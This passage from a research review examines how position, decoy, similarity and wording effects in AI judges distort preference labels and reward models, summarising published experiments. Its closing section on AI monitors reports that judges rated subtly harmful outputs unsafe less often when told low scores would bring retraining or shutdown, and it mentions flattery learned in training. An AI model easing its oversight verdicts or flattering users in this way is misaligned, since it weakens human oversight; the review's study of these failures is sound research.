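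According to the theory, context effects in people come partly from limited attention. If models had the same limitation, more capable ones should be less affected. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to the cues than the two smaller ones, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive than the largest Qwen 3 model. Letting the Qwen 3 models reason first did not reduce the effect and significantly increased it in two of the four. With reasoning, all four showed the predicted changes in sensitivity for one cue, but that cue was practically an instruction on how to think about the purchase.

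Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring what the user wants, which could explain why the frontier models responded most. This would often be reasonable, since someone browsing a page sorted by price probably cares about price, and an assistant that ignored this would be less helpful. The experiment also had no human participants, so the comparison with people is indirect.

### The case for each effect

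The case that AI judges inherit framing effects from human data is moderate. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that sensitivity to wording depends more on pretraining than on instruction data, and human writing makes up the largest share of pretraining data. But the evidence comes from small, old models making management decisions, and the results for the fully tuned versions are less clear. The case is weaker for negation effects, because people's answers stayed fairly stable in the moral dilemmas where models leaned towards "no".

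The attraction effect could well come from human text, but nobody has shown that it does. In the recruiter experiment, decoys still worked when the prompt said that both qualifications were equally important, so inferring the user's preferences from the options does not explain that result. Tuning may have helped the effect appear, but the mixed scores from 2023 are weak evidence even for that.

The case that the effect comes from human data is weaker for compromise. GPT-4 favoured middle candidates, but the digital twins chose the target less often when an extreme product made it the middle option. Choosing the middle is also a safe policy for a judge that doesn't know which quality the user values more, so a model could arrive at it without human examples.

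Similarity effects can appear without being inherited from human data. They can arise whenever near-copies do well on the same prompts, as happened when AI judges compared sibling models.

The evidence for a human origin is weakest for position effects. Networks trained on random points develop them, and models from the same family favour opposite positions. Human ratings may still influence which position a particular judge favours, but even perfectly balanced ratings might not remove the effect, because the network starts out treating positions differently.

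## When training should cancel a distortion and when it should enlarge it

How a judge's distortion affects training depends mainly on whether it is correlated with the content of the answers, whatever the distortion's source. A distortion that favors each kind of answer equally often will average out over many labels. If it consistently favors one kind, the reward model learns a false preference for that kind, and more labels make that preference more certain.

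Reinforcement learning can then enlarge a small false preference. In an idealised formula from Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training changes the odds between two answers as follows:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(β × [r(A) − r(B)])

Here r is the reward model's score, and β is how strongly training weights reward. If β is 10, a false difference of 0.1 in the scores raises a 50% chance to 73%. The next three models use invented numbers for illustration, and they use this formula for any training step.

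### A bonus for coming first

As in the swap experiments, a constant bonus b for first place changes A's log-odds of winning from d to d + b when A comes first and to d − b when it comes second. If d is 0.4 and b is 2, A would win 60% of the time without the bonus, but with it A wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 17% when it comes second.

With random order, A wins 54% of the time on average. The label is weaker than it should be, but it still favours A. This holds for any bonus. If P(x) is the probability that corresponds to log-odds of x, then A's average is

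½ P(d + b) + ½ P(d − b) = ½ + ½ [P(b + d) − P(b − d)]

and the bracket is positive whenever d is positive.

Even with random order, the reward model learns a difference of 0.17 between the answers instead of 0.40, and it takes five to six times as many comparisons to distinguish A's lead from chance.

A fixed order does much more damage. Suppose A comes from a new model and B from an old one, and the developer's script always lists the old model's answer first. The new model's answers then win only 17% of the time, although they are better. The reward model isn't given the order, but it can recognise the old model's style, so the bonus for being listed first becomes a higher score for that style. The order doesn't have to be completely fixed, since A loses its lead in this example if it comes first in fewer than 44% of the comparisons.

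### A style that meets its own near-copies

Randomizing the order of the answers can't remove an effect of which answers are on the menu, because the menu contains the same answers in every order. Suppose a judge picks the best of three answers, all sampled from the model being trained. A share p of the model's answers are in style X and the rest are in style Y, and the two styles are equally good.

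Take a menu with at least one answer in each style. The third answer is another X with probability p and another Y with probability 1 − p. Let a second answer in the same style shift the log-odds of the original by e. An attraction effect makes e positive, and a similarity effect makes it negative. The average log-odds of X over Y are then

p × e − (1 − p) × e = (2p − 1) × e

This average is zero only if both styles are equally common. If the reward model learns it as the difference between the styles, training changes how common they are, which also changes the next round of menus. The table shows two rounds that start with 70% of answers in style X, with β at 2 and e at +0.5 or −0.5.

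| Effect | Share of X at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 70% | 78% | 86% |
| Similarity | 70% | 61% | 56% |

In the first round with attraction, X gets a false advantage of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Training multiplies its odds by exp(2 × 0.20), or about 1.5, which raises its share to 78%. X then appears alongside itself more often, so its false advantage grows to 0.28 in the second round. With similarity, the false disadvantage shrinks as the styles become equally common.

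An attraction effect can therefore spread a worse style. If X were worse by 0.1 in log-odds, its share would still grow if it started at 70%, and would shrink only if it started below 60%. A similarity effect can limit the spread of a better style. If X were better by 0.2 in log-odds, its share would stop growing at 70%.

The loop needs new menus from the updated model in each round. If the developer collects labels only once, the menu effect pushes the model once, in a direction that depends on the original answers. Real loops should be slower than this one, because the similarity effects that AI judges showed with sibling models were much smaller than 0.5.

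### A shift that every answer shares

Rewording an instruction may raise or lower all the scores for a prompt by the same amount. This does no harm if training uses only the differences between scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. The constant also cancels out of the reinforcement learning formula, which depends only on r(A) − r(B).

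A constant shift in scores does matter when the developer uses a fixed threshold. Suppose four answers score 7.4, 7.1, 6.8 and 6.2, and the developer trains the model only on answers that score at least 7. Two answers pass. If a harsher instruction lowers every score by 0.5, none pass, and if a friendlier one raises every score by 0.5, three pass, although the ranking stays the same. The same problem arises when a developer picks the best answers from many prompts and the wording of the instruction differs between prompts.

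The shift doesn't cancel either if the framing is part of the answer. Suppose two equally good reports describe the same software test. One says the program passed 90 of 100 checks, and the other says it failed 10. If positive wording adds 0.5 to a report's log-odds of winning, the positively worded report wins 62% of comparisons. With β at 2, training would raise the share of positively worded reports from 50% to 73% without making the reports more accurate.

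### Dog, cat and feline

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how a strong similarity effect can reverse what a reward model learns. Its simplest example replaces Debreu's car and buses with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" shouldn't take choices from "dog", but in Luce's formula it does.

A reward model based on Luce's formula can rank answers backwards when it is trained on choices by people who treat some answers as equivalent. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another, and each menu has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular answers split the 60% evenly and get 30% each, while the remaining answer gets 40%. The reward model therefore scores the less popular kind higher by log(40/30) = 0.29. If it were trained on menus with one answer of each kind, it would score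 the popular kind higher by log(60/40) = 0.41.

Xu and colleagues prove that the reversal happens whenever the popular kind's share of the votes is smaller than its average share of the answers on mixed menus. If the original model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and each menu has four answers, that average share is 66%. A kind that 60% of people prefer then gets the lower score, and with enough data the trained model produces the other kind almost every time. The same is true of DPO, which trains directly on preferences. When each menu has two answers, a mixed menu always has one of each kind, so the threshold is 50% and the majority's favourite wins.

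The proof assumes two kinds of people, each indifferent between answers of the kind they like. AI judges were far from indifferent between answers from sibling models. When Bakshi and colleagues pooled the prompts, the judges showed a shift of 0.10 in log-odds. A shift of that size would reduce the popular kind of answer's lead from 0.41 to 0.31 and leave the ranking unchanged.

The researchers also produced the reversal with an AI judge, although they had to set up the conditions for it. They used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 usually answered briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. GPT-4 then acted as the annotator, prompted in 70% of cases to choose as someone who wanted to learn more and in 30% as someone who wanted a concise answer. It picked one of GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether the options were one answer from each model or three from GPT-4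 and one from GPT-3.5.

A small reward model trained on 800 menus of two answers picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When trained on 800 menus of four, it was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher than GPT-4's. This happened because the single GPT-3.5 answer won about 30% of the choices, while each of the three GPT-4 answers won about 23%. The published results cover one question, though Xu and colleagues say other questions gave similar results.

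They suggest converting each choice from a long menu into several pairwise choices. Whether this works depends on what the judge reports. In the example with votes of 30%, 30% and 40%, suppose the judge names only its favourite, and the developer records that answer as beating each of the others. The unpopular answer then beats each popular one by 40 to 30, and the error remains. If the judge ranks all three answers, the 60% who want the popular kind put both popular answers above the third. Each popular answer then correctly wins 60% of its comparisons with the unpopular one.

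Inclusive learning, a method that treats the model's own probability of writing an answer as its reward, has a similar problem even when people choose between only two answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can phrase in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can phrase in 100 ways. The method applies the 60-to-40 odds to each pair of phrasings, but the second idea has ten times as many phrasings, so the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Since there are more ways to write a long answer than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers.

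### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the order and menu of options, the wording of the instruction, who the rater was and which criterion they used.

They prove that a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula then ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a probability for each pair that doesn't depend on the order of its two answers, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. Randomizing the order makes the assumption about order true on average, while a fixed order breaks it.

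The last assumption fails in practice because a real reward model uses the same parameters for every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can therefore rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

Under the assumptions, hidden context is harmless if it adds noise that is independent and equally distributed for every answer, because the reward model still ranks the answers by their average value. A bonus for being shown first doesn't quite meet this condition, since one answer gets it only when the other doesn't. But if the order is random and every answer is compared with the same alternatives, a better answer still has a higher average chance of being preferred, so the ranking doesn't change.

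Other hidden context changes the ranking. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose, using invented point values, that 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. The information is worth 1.2 points to the average user, yet it loses 80% of its comparisons, because a comparison records which response a user prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

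Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded affects the verdicts. They tested this on a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the model, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness half, 77% after training on the harmlessness half, and only 53% after training on both.

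Scoring each answer by the low end of its range can also make the scores more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that used the low end did so for 13%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 percentage points lower.

This method should detect a position effect when the answers are shown in random order, because the verdicts on similar pairs would conflict. It can't detect one when the old model's answer always comes first, because the effect then skews the verdicts in the same direction and they remain consistent.

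### A third colour reverses the trained model

The Borda count can make a trained model depend on irrelevant alternatives even if no judge does. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a question about favourite colours. In its simulated population, two in five people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

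If the only options are red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two. When green is added, the researchers calculate each colour's Borda count by adding up its votes across all the pairs. Red gets five votes against green and two against blue, for a total of seven. Blue gets three against each of the others, for a total of six, and green gets two. Red now has the highest count, although nobody changed their mind about red and blue.

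The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The trained model almost always answered blue when the data had two colours, and almost always answered red when it had three.

Judging in pairs doesn't prevent this kind of reversal, which occurred even though every simulated person was consistent and saw only two colours at a time. Red gains on blue because it always beats green, while blue beats green only 60% of the time. The reversal also depends on how often green comes up, because the Borda count, as Halpern and colleagues define it, weights each opponent by how often the developer samples it. If red and blue are equally common, red overtakes blue once green makes up more than 20% of the sampled answers.

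Near-copies of green would therefore help red. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies, and propose giving less weight to answers that have similar answers around them. In a test with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the weighted reward model much less than the standard one. The developer still has to decide which answers count as similar. The weights also correct only for how often each kind of answer appears, so a judge that reacts to near-copies among its options would still produce distorted labels.

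### Training without one score per answer

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a second copy of Gemma with a method designed to produce a *maximal lottery*, a random way of choosing answers that no other way beats on average in a majority comparison. The method doesn't give each answer a score. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it. The second model answered blue almost every time, with or without green in the data. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with a reward model settled on one colour arbitrarily.

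*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to language models. Its method estimates the probability that one answer will be preferred to another, then looks for a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any rival model. Some versions do this by having the model compete with itself.

This removes a distortion that comes from combining verdicts, but not distortions in the verdicts themselves. If a judge prefers positively worded reports, Nash learning will find the model that writes the most appealing positive wording. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say developers should randomise the order of the answers, because a position effect would distort the learned probabilities. A paraphrase can also take over all of the original answer's probability if it beats the original 51% of the time and does equally well against other answers.

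Researchers disagree about how often developers need such methods. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that majority preferences almost certainly contain a cycle once there are enough annotators, which would make single scores a poor fit. But *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that one answer may beat all the others even if there is a cycle among the rest. That cycle matters little if training moves the model towards the best answer.

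In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why reward models work well in practice despite the problem with the Borda count. They point out that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They prove that if every pair of answers has exactly one label, an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score. With several labels per pair, taking the majority verdict before training the reward model restores this guarantee. In the colour example, blue would then have two wins, red one and green none.

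Majority verdicts are practical for an AI judge, which can label each pair many times at little cost. However, the guarantee covers only the labels, not the quality of the answers. If a position effect or a decoy produced the winning verdicts, the reward model would follow those verdicts and give the wrong answer the highest score.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* defends reward models more broadly. It finds that they can produce a model nearly as useful to the average person as the best possible one, provided the answers in the training data have the same distribution as the model's own outputs. If the distributions differ, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is reassuring where people's tastes differ, but it doesn't address judges whose verdicts change depending on which other options they see.

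Developers can also keep the scores and add a model of how the menu affects choices. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) lets the random parts of two answers' values be correlated, as they would be for near-copies. It proves that these correlations can be learned from choices of the best of three answers, but not from choices between two. Menus of three therefore make similarity effects possible and also provide the data to correct for them.

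A correlated model of this kind can represent a similarity effect but not a true attraction effect, because it always satisfies regularity. A model whose scores depend on the menu, such as Zhang and colleagues' DeepHalo, can represent both. To use it for feedback, a developer would have to split each score into the part due to the answer and the part due to the menu, and train only on the part due to the answer.

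### What several judges can average out

Another common remedy is to combine several judges, which works only for errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's log-odds for A are

d + c + its own error

where d is the correct value and c is a distortion that all the judges have in common. Averaging shrinks the judges' own errors towards zero as the panel grows, but it leaves c exactly as it was.

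A majority vote can make a shared distortion worse. The table shows how often the majority is right if the judges err independently. In the second row, a decoy has influenced every judge, so each is right only 40% of the time.

| | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge is right 70% of the time | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| Each judge is right 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 27% |

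Most panels are probably somewhere between fully shared and fully independent errors. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n judges multiplies the variance of the error by

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

If the correlation between judges is 0.3, averaging ten of them reduces the variance to 37% of a single judge's, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 30%. Asking one judge many times helps even less because it averages out only that judge's random variation.

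If several models learned an attraction effect from the same human text, they would probably share it, and a larger panel of judges would not remove it. Position effects differ more between judges, so a larger panel could reduce them, but randomising the order takes less computation.

A developer can check how much two judges' errors overlap by giving them pairs with known answers. If each judge is wrong on 30% of the pairs and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on the same pair about 9% of the time. If both are wrong on the same 25% of pairs, the second judge adds little.

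## What happened when models were trained on distorted labels

Whether a judge's position or menu effects reach a trained model depends first on how developers show the judge the answers. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took about 64,000 instructions and drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the four answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers put all four answers in one prompt so that GPT-4 would apply the same standard to each.

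All five context effects can arise in this format. Near-copies were common because the pool included three sizes of Llama 2, three of WizardLM and two of UltraLM. If every model was equally likely to be chosen, about 28% of the menus had answers from two sizes of the same model.

Cui and colleagues list position bias as a weakness of AI feedback. They shuffled the answers when GPT-4 evaluated their finished models, but do not mention shuffling them for the labelling. If the answers appeared in the order their models were randomly drawn, each model still came first about equally often, so a preference for the first answer would have added noise without favouring any model.

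GPT-4 also critiqued each answer on its own and gave it one overall score. A reward model trained on these separate scores and human data matched human preferences on 69.9% of test pairs on average. A model trained on the same human data and the scores GPT-4 gave when rating several answers together matched 71.0%. Cui and colleagues recommend rating several answers at once, but most of the gap came from one of the four test sets. The joint scores also covered four criteria instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rating answers together.

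*AIR* (2025) recommends the opposite, scoring each answer alone instead of comparing pairs. The researchers labelled answers in several ways, trained models on the results with DPO and compared the models on six benchmarks. This is close to a direct test of the judging format, although the formats differ in more than the number of answers the judge sees. Scoring answers alone also doesn't remove every order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that scores can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores or the criteria.

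Nectar, another public collection, has seven answers to each of 183,000 prompts, or 3.8 million pairs. The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* reports that Nectar's makers had to work around GPT-4's tendency to score answers at the start of the list highest. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, describe what is probably the same project, in which GPT-4 compared every pair of answers to reduce its position bias. Comparing every pair also gave the smallest position effects in Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests with GPT-4o.

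### Three sizes of labeller

The RLAIF experiments by Lee and colleagues are old, but they connect a measured position effect to a trained model. Three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 compared pairs of Reddit post summaries, with each pair presented in both orders. The fourth column of the table is derived from the second and third.

| Labeller | Same slot picked both times | Slot favoured in those pairs | That slot's share of all verdicts | Agreement with people |
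|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | First (94%) | 58% | 78.0% |
| Small | 21% | Second (91%) | 59% | 73.8% |
| Extra small | 56% | Second (99%) | 77% | 62.7% |

Lee and colleagues made each label by averaging the results from the two orders, then trained one summariser on labels from the large model and another on labels from the extra-small one. People preferred the first summariser's work to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the second's 68% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and correcting for length brought both figures to 59%.

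Although one labeller chose by position in more than half of its pairs, the model trained on its labels was about as good as the one trained on the large labeller's. This fits the prediction that averaging over both orders removes most of a constant position bias. But Lee and colleagues didn't train a summariser on labels from a single order, so training might have worked despite the bias even without averaging.

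Lee and colleagues also had the extra-small model score each summary alone during reinforcement learning. In direct comparisons, people preferred the resulting summariser to the one trained on the same model's pairwise labels 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. Scoring summaries alone may have helped because it removes any effect of position. Lee and colleagues credit two other differences: this method doesn't use a separate reward model, and the judge scores new answers as the summariser changes.

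Another of their comparisons comes close to testing the effect of wording. They trained two summarisers on labels from the same judge, which was given a basic question about which summary was better for one set of labels, and detailed instructions and a request to reason first for the other. The labels from the detailed prompt matched human preferences slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), and people significantly preferred the summariser trained on them. The two prompts carry different information, so this is not framing in the strict sense, but the words around the answers did affect the finished model.

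The reward model that produced the better summariser was less accurate. It was right on 74.2% of test pairs, compared with 77.9% for the one trained on the basic prompt's labels. A reward model's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model trained with it will perform.

### Pipelines since then

Judging each pair in both orders is still the standard advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends Zheng and colleagues' rule of recording a tie when the two verdicts disagree. The extra calls add up during reinforcement learning. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a pipeline that randomizes the order of the answers when it collects rewards. The precaution seems necessary, because one existing judge was right on 29.6% of the pairs in one test set when the answers were in one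 order and 75.8% when they were reversed. A third approach, which Pan and colleagues attribute to Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), rewards the judge during training for verdicts that are correct and consistent across both orders.

Some pipelines still judge each pair only once. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested judges that compare images and found gaps of 30 to 35 percentage points between the two orders of presentation. Written criteria reduced the gap to 28 to 32 points, or to 9 to 10 points if people had guided the criteria. The researchers then trained image generators on one judgment per pair. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, FLUX.1-dev improved from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, a test of how well images match their descriptions.

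Both images in each pair came from the generator in training, so neither slot was tied to a particular style. A lean toward one slot should therefore make the labels less informative without teaching the generator anything false. The generator's improvement is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how much more the generator would have improved with a judge that didn't have the lean.

Swapping the order of the answers leaves other distortions in place. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT score pairs of answers in both orders and averaged the scores. People who checked the resulting labels found that 78% were right for open questions, 56% for maths and 48% for multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to detailed, attractively written answers even when they were wrong.

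After training on these labels, the model won more comparisons with the version from before training, but the share of its answers that satisfied human evaluators fell by 4.58 percentage points. That is a difference of 11 of the 240 test prompts, so the estimate is rough. When Li and colleagues had ChatGPT check final answers against known solutions first, about 80% of the maths labels were right, and satisfaction was 2.08 points higher than before training. They also added 1,000 harmful prompts to that run, so better labels may not explain the whole improvement.

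The result supports the general prediction that a distortion tied to the content of the answers persists through training, although a preference for style is not a context effect. Human comparisons can also fail to reveal the damage, since people preferred the more stylish model too.

### Choices that people and judges did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied errors in human choices, AI judgments and reward models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a page that showed only the selected answer. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

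Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer instead, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

People who missed a swap may still have had a reason for their choice. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, and in 21% it matched the substitute. Most of the other explanations were too vague to tell. Ordinary labelling also has no such swaps, and many professional platforms keep both answers on the screen. The experiment is better evidence that raters' explanations are a poor check on their labels, just as the shoppers' explanations were a poor check on their choice of stockings.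 The participants also agreed with the collection's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, which suggests that many pairs were close.

Wu then tested 15 AI judges on 200 pairs each. After a judge chose an answer and gave its reasons, a follow-up message thanked it for preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

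When the first reply gave a verdict without reasons, four of the 15 judges accepted the claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges almost always caught the error either way.

Open pressure changed judges' choices much more often than a false memory did. In another condition, the message described the judge's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The median judge switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 judges because an error in the prompts made the results for two others unusable.

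Wu also reports that judges accepted the false claim more often when their preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if the judge had disagreed with the human label, which is only a rough sign of uncertainty. In most labelling pipelines nobody replies to the judge, so these results matter mainly where a judge sees an earlier verdict, as in the experiments with previous scores.

### Swapping the labels themselves

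For the third experiment, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's collection, then trained two reward models on all the pairs. One model had 86 million parameters and the other had 2 billion. The table shows results for the smaller one.

| Labels swapped at random | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently than with the original labels |
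|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Wu measured signal strength as the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. For the smaller model, the gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger model, when 33% were. Accuracy barely changed at those levels, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the weaker signal.

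Much of the shrinkage follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If an answer wins 90% of its comparisons, randomly swapping 16% of the labels lowers its share to 77% and its log-odds from 2.20 to 1.22. The answer still gets the higher score, so accuracy can hold up while the gap shrinks. Theory predicts that errors favouring neither answer will cancel out in this way.

But the noise did some harm. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. As the labels become less informative about quality, the reward model seems to rely more on length. So if a judge's labels are noisy enough, a reward model trained on them might prefer long answers even if the judge doesn't.

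Errors on close pairs did the most harm. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two further ways, choosing either the pairs with the smallest score gaps or those with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, and the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently. Swapping the pairs with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact, and the smaller model ranked 23% of test pairs differently.

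This result is surprising because mistakes on clear pairs should do more damage than mistakes on close ones. If two answers are equally good, their label is random, so swapping it loses no information. The score gap may be a poor measure of how close two answers really are. If the result holds up, though, it is bad news for AI feedback, because context effects mostly change close verdicts.

Wu used these rewards to select answers, not to train a language model. A small Gemma model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the best of up to 64, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as more labels were wrong, and disappeared at 50%. This was inevitable, since swapping half the labels at random leaves no information in them. More worryingly, every reward model scored its own picks higher when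 it had more answers to choose from, even when the picks were no better than random.

Real datasets can contain errors on this scale. Wu recounts that someone manually inspecting UltraFeedback found a scoring bug months after the dataset's release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

None of Wu's experiments tested labels distorted by a context effect, but position effects allow a rough comparison. PaLM 2's extra-small model picked the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs. If Lee and colleagues had shown each pair once, in random order, the model would have chosen the less preferred answer in about half of those pairs, or 28% of all pairs. That is close to Wu's condition with 30% of labels swapped, except that more of the errors would probably fall on closely matched pairs. Wu did not test anything like a setup where one model's answers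 always come first, in which errors might be just as common but would all favour the same model.

### A lean that faded during training

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked a position effect through the training of a judge that compares two pieces of creative writing and scores each from 0 to 10. To produce training examples, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs in both orders. Claude gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs for which Claude agreed with the known preference in both orders, then trained Qwen3-32B-Base on both orderings of each pair.

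These examples favoured neither slot, but the new judge favoured the text that came second. This bias can't have come from Claude, which favoured the text that came first. The small networks that Wu, Wang and colleagues trained on random points also developed position effects from balanced data, so the bias may have come from the model itself rather than from its examples.

Jia and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the judge gave the preferred text the higher score and −1 when it gave it the lower one. The training data again contained both orders, so a judge that always picks the second text is right half the time and receives an average reward of zero. The share of verdicts for the first text gradually moved to about 50%. It still varied between batches of examples, but giving more weight to correct verdicts for the position the judge chose less often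 reduced the variation.

A judge that guesses would also split its choices evenly, so an even split doesn't show that the judge ignores order. On two sets of Chinese writing, the finished judge was right in only 57.5% and 54.8% of cases. Jia and colleagues report the average preference for one position, and swapping the order might still have reversed many individual verdicts.

Jia and colleagues then trained a writing model with this judge, which compared each new text with another that the model had written for the same prompt. The model scored 3.84 on an in-house test. A model trained with an ordinary reward model scored 2.83 and added far more unnecessary praise and explanation of its own work. But the two runs differed in both the type of reward and the training method. They did not train a writing model with the judge from before its bias faded, so the effect of that bias on the writing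 is unknown.

### Which predictions have been tested

The table lists predictions about training that have at least a partial test.

| Prediction | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors weaken a reward model without reversing its ranking | Wu's random swaps | Mostly supported up to 30%, though the reward model relied more on length |
| Averaging both orders makes a strong lean nearly harmless | Lee and colleagues' extra-small labeller | Consistent, but no comparison with a single order |
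| A preference tied to an answer's style passes into the trained model | Li and colleagues' basic method | Supported |
| Several similar answers on a menu can reverse the ranking | Xu and colleagues' reward model for the Oppenheimer question | Supported for a judge prompted to choose by style |
| An added option can reverse the trained model's choice even if every judge is consistent | Maura-Rivero and colleagues' colours | Supported with simulated preferences |

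Amplification is harder to find in real training runs. Wu cites theoretical work by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) in which training makes a model flatter users more when the labels favour flattery. But direct tests with context effects are scarce. The published experiments do not show whether presenting answers in a fixed order teaches a model the style of those in the favoured position, whether an attraction effect spreads a common style over several rounds, or whether a judge that prefers positive wording trains a model to write more positive reports.

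The prediction about a fixed order would be the easiest to test. Researchers could pair answers from two equally good models with recognisable styles, and have a judge with a strong position bias label the same pairs three times: with one model's answer always first, in random order, and with both orders averaged. They would then train the same starting model on each set of labels. If the theory is right, only the fixed order should shift the trained model towards one of the two styles, and reversing that order should shift it towards the other. The random order should produce a weaker reward model than averaging, but one that favours neither style.

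## Context effects when models check other models

Errors in oversight are less likely to cancel out than errors in training labels, because a single verdict can decide whether a person looks at what an agent did. The judge often reads only one record, so it can't compare two answers in both orders and average the results. Many monitoring systems also compare the judge's score with a fixed threshold, so wording that lowers every score lets bad cases through.

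AI companies already use models to monitor other models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that includes detectors that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews what agents do, an agent that investigates, and a human response. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a related service for customers, which checks an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns that this monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, so a flag means only that someone should review the case. The agent keeps running while the monitor checks it, so even a correct flag may come too late to prevent an action.

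### Telling the judge what is at stake

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdict changes when the judge is told what will happen to the model it is judging. The study collected 1,520 responses to prompts from MT-Bench and from two benchmarks that test how models handle harmful requests, HarmBench and WildGuard. A quarter of the responses were safe, a quarter subtly harmful, a quarter openly harmful and a quarter refusals.

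Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline system prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three conditions added a short notice to it. One notice said that consistently low scores would lead to retraining, another that they would lead to permanent shutdown, and the third that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

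The notices had their clearest effect on the subtly harmful responses. The table shows the results for HarmBench, with changes in percentage points.

| Judge | Rated unsafe at baseline | Retraining notice | Shutdown notice | Deployment notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
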